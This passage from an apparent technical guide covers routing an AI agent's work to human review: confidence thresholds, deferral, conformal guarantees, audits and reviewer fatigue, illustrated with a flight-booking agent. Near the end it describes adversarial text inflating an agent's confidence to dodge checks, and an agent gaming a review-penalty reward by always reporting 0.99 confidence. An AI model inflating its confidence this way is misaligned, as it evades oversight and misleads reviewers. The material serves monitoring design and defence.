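The thresholds follow from this table. Suppose an instruction is clear with probability $p$ and otherwise ambiguous. The expected loss is $5(1-p)$ for carrying it out and $p$ for asking, so the robot should go ahead only if $p$ is above 5/6, or about 0.83. The threshold is 2/3 if the instruction might instead be infeasible, and 18/19, or about 0.95, if it might be unsafe. When several kinds of doubt are present, the robot compares the expected losses of all three actions.

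Derner fitted the system to household instructions, then tested it unchanged in other settings, using written decisions by three small models. On household instructions, its average loss was 0.28 per instruction. The average was 0.57 to 0.83 for an agent without the safeguard and for two prompts, one of which stated the losses. In two new robot settings, the system was significantly better in only 9 of 18 comparisons, though never significantly worse. It carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the test. Each decision needed eleven model outputs instead of one.

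The study also found a problem with relying only on agreement between samples. A model often gives the same answer in all ten samples, and a calibration correction then assigns every unanimous vote the same probability. If that probability is below the threshold, no answer passes. In two of the six model configurations, a version that relied on the vote alone never carried out a clear instruction for this reason. The flight agent would have the same problem with a threshold of 0.97 if unanimous fee calculations were right 95% of the time. Adding scores that take many values, as Derner did, avoids this.

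### Setting the thresholds together

Thresholds calculated one at a time are only a starting point, because the value of one check depends on the other scores. Catching a mistake in the fee, for example, doesn't help if the agent has the wrong Friday. At a task confidence of 0.55, the second model in the flight example is worth using only when output confidence is below 0.77. Once the customer has confirmed the date, that threshold rises to 0.87. The router should therefore send a fee with a confidence of 0.80 to the second model only after the customer confirms the date.

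Thresholds also interact because one check decides which cases reach the next. *BalanceRAG* (Jia, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a question-answering system with two thresholds. The model first answers from memory. If its uncertainty is above the first threshold, it retrieves documents and answers again. If its uncertainty about the new answer is above the second threshold, it abstains.

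Suppose a company accepts errors in at most 5% of its answers. In a test, the model gives 600 answers from memory, 18 of them wrong, and 200 after retrieval, 13 of them wrong. The retrieved answers have an error rate of 6.5%, so a builder who applies the limit to each stage separately would have to reject some of them. But across both stages, only 31 of 800 answers are wrong, or 3.9%. Setting the two thresholds together lets the system keep correct answers that the builder would otherwise reject.

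To choose the pair, Jia and colleagues test a grid of possible thresholds on labelled questions, counting how many answers each pair accepts and how many of those are wrong. They then calculate the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were 5%. For 31 errors in 800 accepted answers, the probability is about 0.08, which would pass a test at the 10% level, while 32 errors would fail. Testing many pairs makes a pass by chance more likely, so the method divides one allowance for false passes among the pairs. When a pair passes, the method moves its share to neighbouring pairs that accept more answers. The system uses the passing pair that accepts the most answers.

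With probability $1-\delta$, the true error rate among accepted answers is then at most the chosen limit. Jia and colleagues tested the method on three sets of factual questions with eight models. With $\delta$ at 0.10, the test error exceeded the limit in fewer than 10% of random splits at every limit they tried. Under strict limits, methods that handled the stages separately often found no usable thresholds. The method can also cap how often the system retrieves documents by requiring each pair of thresholds to pass a second test for that rate.

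A limit on the overall error rate can hide a high error rate in one group. In the example, retrieved answers are still wrong 6.5% of the time. For the flight agent, the limit would count a wrong fee and a wrong Friday equally, although one costs ten times as much. A builder could use the second test to set a separate limit on wrong Fridays. The grid also grows quickly, since four thresholds with 20 possible values each give 160,000 combinations. Few companies have enough labelled runs to tell them apart.

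A simpler procedure is to choose the thresholds that would have had the lowest cost on past cases. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) does this for a single threshold in a system that sends support tickets to the right team. It calculates the average cost of every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99, of accepting every ticket and of deferring every ticket. It then tests the best option once on tickets that weren't used to choose it. With four thresholds, a builder can start from the formula's values, adjust one at a time on logged runs and stop when the total cost no longer falls. It is sensible to include checking everything and checking nothing among the options, because a weak score may do no better than one of them.

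### Why a borrowed threshold can fail

A threshold that works for one model can be useless for another. Matsnev tried three thresholds for when the agent should ask the user about the incomplete shopping and household tasks. At a threshold of 0.75, the agent asks only when task confidence is 0.25 or lower. Recall is the share of incomplete requests on which the agent asked.

| Ask at a request uncertainty of | GPT-5.1, ALFWorld: recall | GPT-5.1, ALFWorld: F1 | DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, ALFWorld: recall | DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, ALFWorld: F1 | DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, WebShop: F1 |
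|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.621 | 0.735 | 0.976 | 0.707 | 0.542 |
| 0.50 | 0.484 | 0.638 | 0.929 | 0.722 | 0.614 |
| 0.75 | 0.037 | 0.071 | 0.977 | 0.878 | 0.192 |

At a threshold of 0.75, GPT-5.1 almost stopped asking on the household tasks, and its recall fell to 0.04. The same threshold gave DeepSeek-v3.2-exp its best F1 on those tasks, 0.88, and its worst F1 on the shopping tasks. A builder therefore has to choose a separate threshold for each model and kind of task.

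DeepSeek's recall on the household tasks rose from 0.929 to 0.977 with a higher threshold, which the threshold alone can't explain. If the agent's scores had stayed the same, raising the threshold could only have reduced the number of questions. But the agents ran again for each threshold, with its value in the prompt. The model may have adjusted its scores to suit the action it was going to take, or the runs may have differed by chance. Keeping the threshold out of the prompt prevents that adjustment. It also lets the builder try every threshold on one set of logged scores, at least up to the agent's first question.

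Stating the costs in the prompt is not a reliable alternative. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering very hard questions as the penalty for errors rose, even when their stated confidence implied that they should abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the decision to abstain did depend on both the model's confidence and the threshold in its instructions, but the models applied that threshold less exactly than code that compares two numbers would.

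### When reviewers can take only so many cases

A company may not be able to check everything that is worth checking according to the formula. The risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate among unchecked outputs changes with the amount of review. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark of when models should decline to answer, describes the curve as a plot of the error rate among answered questions against the share of questions answered, as the threshold varies. For the flight agent, coverage is the share of changes that go through unchecked. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 changes a day.

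| Check changes below | Changes checked | Coverage | Errors in unchecked changes | Error rate in unchecked changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 0 | 100% | 84 | 8.4% |
| 0.75 | 100 | 90% | 44 | 4.9% |
| 0.90 | 250 | 75% | 20 | 2.7% |
| 0.97 | 500 | 50% | 5 | 1.0% |

If the company has staff for only 250 checks a day, it has to use a threshold of 0.90, although 0.97 would be better at the costs in the 200-dollar example. The table also shows that staff for the next 250 checks would cover 15 more errors and be worth about 1,165 dollars a day after paying for the checks and false alarms. Checking the last 500 changes too would lose about 1,695 dollars a day, because they contain only 5 errors.

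With a fixed review budget, the router only has to rank cases correctly, so overconfident scores do less harm. But the number of uncertain cases varies from day to day. When it is high, a fixed threshold sends reviewers too many cases, while reviewing a fixed share of cases lets more errors through.

Ranking by confidence works only if every mistake costs the same. Otherwise the router should rank cases by how much a check is worth. With the other costs as before, checking a group booking with a confidence of 0.97 and a possible loss of 2,000 dollars is worth about 43 dollars. Checking a small fee with a confidence of 0.80 and a possible loss of 20 dollars loses about 1.60 dollars.

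The curve treats an unanswered case as if nothing had happened yet. But as Lin and colleagues point out, an agent that stops halfway may leave partial work or changes it can't reverse. A builder should therefore calculate the curve at the point where the router acts, not only for finished runs.

### Whether the reviewer would do better

The cost formula uses one catch rate for all cases, whereas learning to defer takes account of how accurate the reviewer is on each one. Let $r(x)$ be 1 if the system hands case $x$ to the expert and 0 if it keeps it, $f(x)$ the system's answer, $m(x)$ the expert's answer, $y$ the right answer and $\ell$ the loss from a mistake. The method trains the system and the handover rule together to minimise

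$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(1-r(x))\,\ell(f(x),y) + r(x)\,\bigl(\ell(m(x),y) + c_{\text{ask}}\bigr)\bigr],$$

where $c_{\text{ask}}$ is the cost of asking the expert. Suppose an expert costs 12 dollars and a mistake 200. If the agent has a 30% chance of being wrong and the expert 28%, handing over saves 4 dollars in expected mistakes and isn't worth it. If the agent has a 10% chance of being wrong and the expert 1%, it saves 18 dollars and is. The router should keep the case with the lower confidence and hand over the other one.

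Lin and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Mozannar and Sontag that several common objectives for training such a rule can miss the best rule even with unlimited data. Mozannar and Sontag instead treat "defer" as one more label that the model can predict. A company without the data for this can keep records of how often its experts are right on each kind of case, and use those rates in the comparison.

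If neither the agent nor the expert is likely to be right, the system may do best to decline. For example, if the fare rules contradict each other, neither a stronger model nor a human expert can settle the fee, and the agent should contact the airline. *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) splits the expected loss into the part a better model could remove and the part that would remain, and uses the two to choose between answering, handing over and abstaining. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where a model judges whether one sentence follows from the other, choosing among all three options gave a lower loss than either two-way rule.

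The timing of a handover also matters in an agent's run. An expert who takes over before the agent changes a flight booking can still choose the right flight, but one who takes over afterwards may be unable to get the old seat back. Waiting may give the agent more evidence about whether it needs help, but it may take an irreversible step first. The threshold should therefore be strictest just before such a step.

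### Conformal prediction and KnowNo

Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a guarantee and doesn't require calibrated scores. KnowNo (Ren et al., 2023) applies it to robots. A language model gives a probability to each of several possible actions, and KnowNo keeps the plausible ones. If only one is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person.

The threshold for "plausible" comes from past cases. Suppose a builder has 99 requests with known right actions and records the probability the model gave to the right action in each. The tenth-lowest probability, say 0.20, becomes the threshold. For a new request, the agent keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.20, and the chance that the right one is among them is at least 90%. If the model gives 0.55 to 9 October and 0.45 to 16 October, the agent keeps both and asks. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.15, the agent keeps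 only 9 October and goes ahead with it.

The guarantee requires the new request to come from the same mix of cases as the old ones, and Derner notes that it doesn't hold when the setting changes. It also averages over all requests, including those where the agent asks. The right action may be missing in 100 of 1,000 requests. If the agent acts alone on 400 of the 1,000, all 100 could be among those 400, making a quarter of its unaided actions wrong. The guarantee in Jia and colleagues' method instead covers the error rate among accepted answers, which is closer to what routing requires. Neither guarantee accounts for how serious each error is.

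The guarantee is harder to maintain in runs with many steps. An agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones, so after a mistake it can face situations that were rare in the past cases, and the guarantee for those steps no longer holds. Even if each step's guarantee holds, the risks add up. Lin and colleagues note that without a model of how the steps depend on each other, the best general limit on the risk for a run of $T$ steps is $T\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the limit for one step. For 12 steps at 5% each, that is 60%. To keep the whole run within 10%, each step would need a limit of 0.83%. That takes at least 119 past cases per step and makes the agent keep more actions, so it asks more often. The alternative is to calibrate on whole runs. Lin and colleagues cite work by Kotte that sets the thresholds for all the stages of a pipeline together, so one guarantee covers every stage.

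### Whether acting now would change the outcome

All these thresholds assume that a riskier case benefits more from a check, which is true if the check catches the same share of errors everywhere, as in the cost formula. But a run that is nearly out of steps might have a 90% chance of failing, and a check might rescue only 2% of such failures. With the other costs from the 200-dollar example, checking that run loses 0.50 dollars on average, while checking a run with a 10% chance of failing that can usually be rescued gains about 11 dollars. A threshold on intervention advantage, the expected gain from acting now instead of continuing, can select the second run and skip the first, which a threshold on a failure score can't do.

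Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured how much this matters. They replayed household tasks from ALFWorld to a chosen point and tried three actions from there: letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert and quitting. They then calculated each rule's regret, which is how far its results fell short, on average, of the best action at each point.

A rule that acted on the predicted probability of failure had a regret of 0.51. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same kind of predictor on the same 26 features to predict how useful a handover would be, regret fell to 0.09. At points with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%, and recalibration couldn't separate the two groups. Recalibrating a related confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left regret at 0.318, because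 it didn't change the order of the cases.

In a live test on 300 new tasks, the controller could hand over to GPT-5.4. The rule based on failure risk handed over in 48% of the tasks, and 37% of all tasks were completed. A controller trained on the outcomes of handovers handed over in 35%, and 45% of all tasks were completed. When every task was handed over, 40% were completed.

These gains may not carry over to every system. The improvement was smaller on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks. It was close to zero on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only help was a second look by the same model. The live controller's overall score was only 0.03 better than quitting every task immediately, because the scoring penalised a failure as heavily as it rewarded a success. Training requires trying several actions from the same point, which a travel company can do only in a test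 copy of its booking system. In a separate test with four actions, running only a quarter of the extra trials preserved 92% of the gain.

A company can get a rougher estimate from a small pilot, as *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) recommends. In that study, a second model interrupted agents during their runs. The results depended less on how well the second model predicted failure than on how the agent reacted to correction. Agents that usually succeeded did worse with interruptions, while weak agents gained a few percentage points at most. To see why, suppose an interruption rescues 20% of the runs that would have failed and ruins 5% of those that would have succeeded. An agent with a 60% success rate gains 5 points, but one with a 90% success rate loses 2.5. The pilot should therefore count the runs a check ruins as well as those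 it rescues.

### When consequences should override confidence

For some actions, the cost formula requires more certainty than any score can provide. Suppose a mistaken cancellation of a conference group's flights would cost 50,000 dollars. If the other costs are the same as in the 200-dollar example, the router should skip the check only when the chance of an error is below about 1 in 8,000. To show that the agent is that reliable, the company would need roughly 24,000 similar cancellations without a mistake. The company should therefore have a person approve every such cancellation, whatever the agent's confidence. Likewise, a threshold of 0.9995 for the fresh seat reading means, in practice, rereading every time.

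A fixed rule is also better when the scores don't measure the danger. A request to change someone else's booking can be clear, with all four scores near 1, and still come from a person who has no right to make it. Derner's system counts such an instruction as unsafe, and a booking system can enforce the same rule by checking who is logged in. A fixed rule is also better for a new model whose scores nobody has yet compared with outcomes. Until the company has labelled outcomes for that comparison, the risk of the action is a better guide than the confidence scores.

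Lin and colleagues describe capability gating, which applies such rules before a run starts. The system sorts operations into risk tiers and withholds the most dangerous ones, so the agent can't use them even when it is confident. The flight agent might search fares and read bookings freely, change a single passenger's flight if its scores pass the thresholds, and need approval to cancel a non-refundable ticket. The tiers are crude, but they limit how much harm the agent can do when the scores are wrong.

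Rules of this kind send easy cases to reviewers along with hard ones, so the list should be short. Whether an action can be undone is often a better criterion than its price. An expensive change may cost almost nothing to reverse if the airline allows free cancellation within 24 hours, but a message with a passenger's details can't be recalled once it reaches the wrong person, even though it was nearly free to send.

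## Testing the router and finding the errors it misses

A router with carefully calculated thresholds may do no better than a much simpler rule. To find out, a builder can test the whole system, including the work the router leaves unchecked.

### Comparing routers at equal cost

Checking more work nearly always lets fewer errors through, so the rules should be compared on the same budget. In this example, the agent makes 1,000 changes a day, 84 of them wrong, and the company can pay for 250 checks. A standard check catches 80% of the errors it examines. The results for the last three rules are invented.

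| Rule | Checks | Errors caught | Final error rate | Needless checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 1,000 | 67 (80%) | 1.7% | 916 |
| Check at random | 250 | 17 (20%) | 6.7% | 229 |
| Check by action type, such as group bookings | 250 | 27 (32%) | 5.7% | 216 |
| Check when a single score is below 0.90 | 250 | 51 (61%) | 3.3% | 186 |
| Check according to four scores | 250 | 59 (70%) | 2.5% | 184 |

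Comparison with the random rule shows whether a score is informative, and comparison with the action-type rule shows whether it improves on a rule that needs no scores. In the last row, the router with four scores sends almost the same number of wrong changes to verification as the router with a single score (66 and 64). Most of its advantage comes from choosing better checks, which catch 90% of the errors instead of 80%. To separate the effect of selecting cases from the effect of choosing checks, a builder can add a router that selects cases with the single score and uses the four scores only to choose the check.

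Delay should be measured separately, because two routers with equal budgets can keep customers waiting for very different lengths of time. If 30 of the day's checks are questions that customers take 20 minutes each to answer, they add 10 hours of waiting. The other 220 add only about 7 minutes in total if they are two-second seat readings. An average would hide the few customers who wait longest, so the builder should also report the slowest 5% of cases.

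Some published studies include the random baseline. In *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a small open model attempted 262 computer tasks and handed over to Claude Opus 5 when its activations resembled those from its past failures. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the small model, the system completed 73.7% of the tasks. Handing over the same share at random completed 61.7% but cost less. At equal cost, the system's lead fell from 11.9 points to 9.1. Opus alone completed 72.9% and cost more than either method.

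Part of LEASH's lead probably comes from another feature, which lets the small model keep monitoring after a handover and make Opus reconsider an action. Without this feature, the system completed 67.9% of tasks. Wang and colleagues also shuffled the timing of handovers on the tasks that LEASH escalated most often. This reduced success from 64.6% to 60.4% and raised the cost per task from $0.67 to $0.79.

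Routing by confidence doesn't always beat routing at random. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026), a small model judged whether documents supported 495 claims, and the claims it was unsure about went to GPT-6 Astra. This cost about a third as much as using Astra for every claim, with similar accuracy, but sending the same share of claims at random did just as well. The two models were almost equally accurate, so routing could do little to improve accuracy. The combined system also approved 19.2% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14.1% for Astra alone, a difference that the average accuracy didn't show.

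No published study appears to compare all four scores with a single score using the same amount of verification. LEASH uses two scores, one for the request and one for each action, but both estimate whether the small model will fail. Matsnev compared two scores with one, but didn't keep the number of questions the same. A full comparison needs to identify which kind of error occurred and at which step, but Oh and colleagues found that only 4 of 44 agent benchmarks had labels for every turn.

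### Replaying saved runs

When checks happen only after the agent has finished, a builder can test many rules on the same saved runs. A check in the middle of a run changes what the agent does next, so each rule then needs new runs in a test copy of the environment.

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use saved runs to find the cheapest threshold that meets a reliability target, then test it unchanged on new cases. The threshold passes only if the lower confidence limit for reliability is above the target. Testing on new cases matters because reusing the old ones can inflate the results. In Do Rosario and Atef's study, choosing and testing the threshold on the same claims made accuracy look 1.7 points higher.

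Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. Without review, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to reach a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

Those shares rest on an assumption about how often reviewed cases end up right. If a share $c$ of cases goes through unchecked, with accuracy $a$, and reviewed cases have accuracy $a_h$, the reliability of the whole system is

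$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,a_h.$$

In the flight example, a threshold of 0.90 leaves 75% of changes unchecked, and 97.3% of those are right. For 95% of all changes to be right, at least 88% of the reviewed ones must be right after review. The company can compare that minimum with its reviewers' record.

Wrong labels can distort all these results. *Veritas* (2026) audited the official checking programs for 82 tasks in the benchmark Agents' Last Exam and found that 27 accepted a wrong result or rejected a right one. In *VeriCUA* (2026), a system for verifying computer tasks appeared to approve 28 failed runs, but the official evaluator was wrong about roughly 18 of them. A builder should examine a sample of apparent router errors by hand before adjusting the thresholds.

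### Confident errors

The single-score router in the table never checks 20 of the 84 wrong changes, because their scores are 0.90 or higher. Lowering the error rate among doubtful cases does not reduce these confident errors, and they appear in the router's logs only if a customer complains.

Shared evidence can make confident errors common. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) models nine agents voting on a yes-or-no question. Each agent is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in 10% of cases they all rely on the same faulty evidence and err much more often. A verifier that is wrong 2% of the time can check about a quarter of the cases.

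| Agent error rate with faulty evidence | Final error: check the closest votes | Final error: check at random | Final error: check where the expected gain is largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.9% | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| 90% | 10.0% | 9.4% | 6.7% |

In the second row, checking the most doubtful cases is worse than checking at random. With faulty evidence, all nine agents are wrong with probability $0.9^9 = 0.39$, which accounts for 3.9% of all cases. Under normal conditions, all nine are correct with probability $0.8^9 = 0.13$, or 12.1% of all cases. About 24% of unanimous votes are therefore wrong, so the best policy checks those first. The model is synthetic, but the same failure could happen if nine copies of the flight agent read the same truncated fare list.

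### Auditing a random sample of unchecked work

Auditing a random sample of the work that the router let through, including the highest-scoring cases, can reveal errors it missed. If the true error rate is $p$, the probability of finding no errors in $n$ random audits is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 with $n = 300$ gives $p = 0.00994$, so if 300 audits find no errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%.

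| Errors found in 300 audits | Upper limit on the error rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% |
| 8 | 4.8% |

In the flight example, 2.7% of the unchecked changes are wrong, so 300 audits would find about 8 errors. If the company audits 10% of its 750 unchecked changes each day, it needs four days to reach 300.

The auditor needs better evidence than the agent had, such as the airline's own schedule or the customer's confirmation of the date. If an audit detects only 80% of errors, finding none in 300 cases puts the true error rate below about 1.2%, rather than the 1% it would be if the audit caught every error.

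An early audit can also show which records to check next. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes a pilot audit of 350 records labelled by an AI model. The audit found 62 cases the model had missed and only 8 it had flagged wrongly, so the paper recommends auditing more unflagged records next.

Better agents need larger audits. Showing an error rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks without finding an error. The number of labels needed to test calibration grows even faster. According to *The Verification Tax* (2026), it grows at least with the square of the improvement in error rate if the acceptable calibration gap shrinks in proportion to that rate. An agent with a tenth as many errors would then need about 100 times as many labels. The paper also shows that signals without true labels, such as agreement between samples or a model's judgement, can't guarantee calibration.

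### Correcting the bias in verification data

The labels that verification produces are a biased sample for recalibrating the scores, because the router chose those cases for being doubtful. In the flight example, 64 of the 250 checked changes (25.6%) are wrong, compared with 8.4% of all changes.

There are also no labels for changes scored above 0.90. Isotonic regression gives any higher score the same value as the highest labeled group. Among changes scored between 0.75 and 0.90, 84% are right, so it would lower a score of 0.99 to about 0.84, even though 97.3% of the changes above 0.90 are right. With the adjusted scores, the router would send every change to verification.

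Random audits supply the missing labels, but the builder has to weight them. Suppose the company checks all 250 doubtful changes and audits 10% of the other 750, finding 2 errors in 75 audits. Pooling the labels gives 66 errors in 325 cases, or 20%, which is still far too high. Each audited change stands for ten unchecked ones, so its error should count ten times:

$$\frac{64 \times 1 + 2 \times 10}{1{,}000} = 8.4\%.$$

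This is inverse probability weighting, in which each label's weight is one divided by the probability that the company collected it. The builder can use the same weights to fit the calibration correction. Daily estimates are noisy, ranging from 6.4% when the audits find no errors to 10.4% when they find four, so it is better to pool several weeks. Weighting can't correct for cases that had no chance of being checked.

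When low tool confidence triggers a check against a second source, the result provides a label for the tool but not for the task. The audits should therefore label all four conditions (output, task, tools and environment), whatever their scores.

Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, use these weights to adjust the threshold automatically. Their method checks everything below the threshold $\tau$ and audits the rest with a small probability. Whenever it finds an error in a case that it had a probability $\pi$ of checking, it changes the threshold to

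$$\tau + \eta\,\frac{1 - \pi - \alpha}{\pi},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of errors that may escape and $\eta$ is the step size. With $\alpha = 0.2$, $\eta = 0.01$ and audits of 10%, an error found below the threshold lowers it by 0.002. An error found in a random audit raises it by 0.07, because it suggests that many others got through.

In the long run, the share of errors that escape approaches $\alpha$, however poor the scores are. Poor scores only increase the number of checks. With these settings, the guarantee is accurate to within 10 percentage points after 1,100 errors, or about 13 days in the flight example, so it takes effect more slowly when errors are rare. The guarantee also assumes that the auditor is always right. In tests on safety screening, text annotation and data labelling, the escape rate was generally close to the target, though slightly above it for two of the three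 methods on one safety benchmark.

### When someone or something inflates the scores

Random audits also protect against manipulated scores. Text from a web page or tool enters the same context as the agent's own notes, so it can change the agent's stated confidence. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that adversarial input could significantly distort stated confidence.

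Text can have this effect without an attacker. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), changing only the context around a problem increased the share of problems on which the model stated its maximum confidence of 99. The increase was significant in every condition (p < 0.001), though the study didn't test whether the higher confidence was justified. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) compared answers with no context, correct context and misleading context. With misleading context, models gave wrong answers to questions they had previously answered correctly, while their measured uncertainty stayed low. The problem therefore remains even when uncertainty is measured rather than stated by the model.

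Manipulation can also lower confidence. *URAG* (2026) changed only the confidence figures shown to systems that answer from retrieved documents. When the figures were misleading, most systems became less accurate and less certain. In a router, unjustified doubt would send reviewers cases that don't need review.

The best defence is to use signals that the software computes outside the model, such as the age of a reading on its own clock, the number of rows in a list or the identity of the logged-in user. A web page that claims its prices are current can't change the software's record of when it read them. Actions with a high potential loss should also go to a mandatory check regardless of their scores, so that an attacker can't avoid the check by inflating a score. Oh and colleagues recommend limiting access to signals that could help an attacker, testing the system adversarially and monitoring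 it for abuse.

A builder who still needs the model's own confidence can ask for it again in a fresh context. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) proposes this as a test of whether confidence depends on the context that produced the answer. The builder gives the model only the original question and answer, without the earlier instructions or confidence reports. The flight agent's model would get the request and the planned change, but not the web pages it had read. Misleading text can still have an effect if it has already shaped the answer.

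The agent's own training can inflate scores too. If a company trains its agent with a penalty of 0.1 for every check, to save reviewers' time, the agent can avoid the penalty by reporting 0.99 whether or not its work is right. Suppose the agent is wrong 10% of the time and 5% of unchecked work is audited. The penalty for a confident error found in an audit would have to exceed 20 for this strategy to lower the agent's expected reward, since 0.05 × 0.10 × 20 = 0.1. Leaving the number of checks out of the reward is simpler.

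### Drift after an update

Scores can also become unreliable when a company replaces the model or a tool changes. Cao found that a correction that works on average can be badly wrong for a particular new agent, so each new version needs its own test. The company can first run the new version on logged requests, without letting it change any bookings, and compare its scores with the known outcomes. It can then check a larger share of real booking changes until it has enough labels.

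The share of work below each threshold is a useful early warning because it can be measured without labels. If a new model is introduced and the share of changes sent to verification drops from 25% one week to 10% the next, the model may be more accurate or only more confident, and only audits can distinguish the two.

Audits take longer to show clearly whether the error rate has changed. With 75 audits a day and an error rate of 2.7%, the flight company expects to find about 10 errors in five days. If the error rate doubles, it expects to find about 20, which is about three standard deviations above normal. Doubling the number of daily audits after an update would halve the wait.

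Each score can drift separately, so the log should include the version of the model and of every tool. An update to the fare tool may change its error rate but doesn't affect how fast seats sell. During a holiday season, seats may sell at a different rate while the tool's error rate stays the same.

### When reviewers approve by habit

A router can also fail by sending people more cases than they can examine. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that review capacity doesn't grow just because agents produce more work, and argues that even careful people will review superficially when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote.

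In the flight example, reviewers receive 250 changes a day containing 64 errors, and they catch 51. Raising the threshold to 0.97 doubles the queue to 500 changes, which contain 79 errors. If the extra work lowers the reviewers' catch rate from 80% to 50%, they catch only about 40 errors, so more get through than before. The higher threshold helps only if reviewers still catch at least 65% of the errors in the queue.

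A company can measure how carefully reviewers read cases by mixing a few cases with known errors into the queue and counting how many they catch. It must make sure that none of these cases reaches a real booking. It should also track the time spent on each case and how often a review changes the result, since the number of approvals doesn't show how carefully anyone read the cases. If reviewers approve nearly everything within seconds and miss the planted errors, the company should shorten the queue by removing the checks with the lowest expected value.

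Separate scores can make each review quicker. The reviewer can see both records side by side and notice that the fare tool lists the ticket as changeable but the airline's rules don't, rather than seeing only "confidence 0.68". The reviewer can then resolve that conflict without repeating the agent's whole run.
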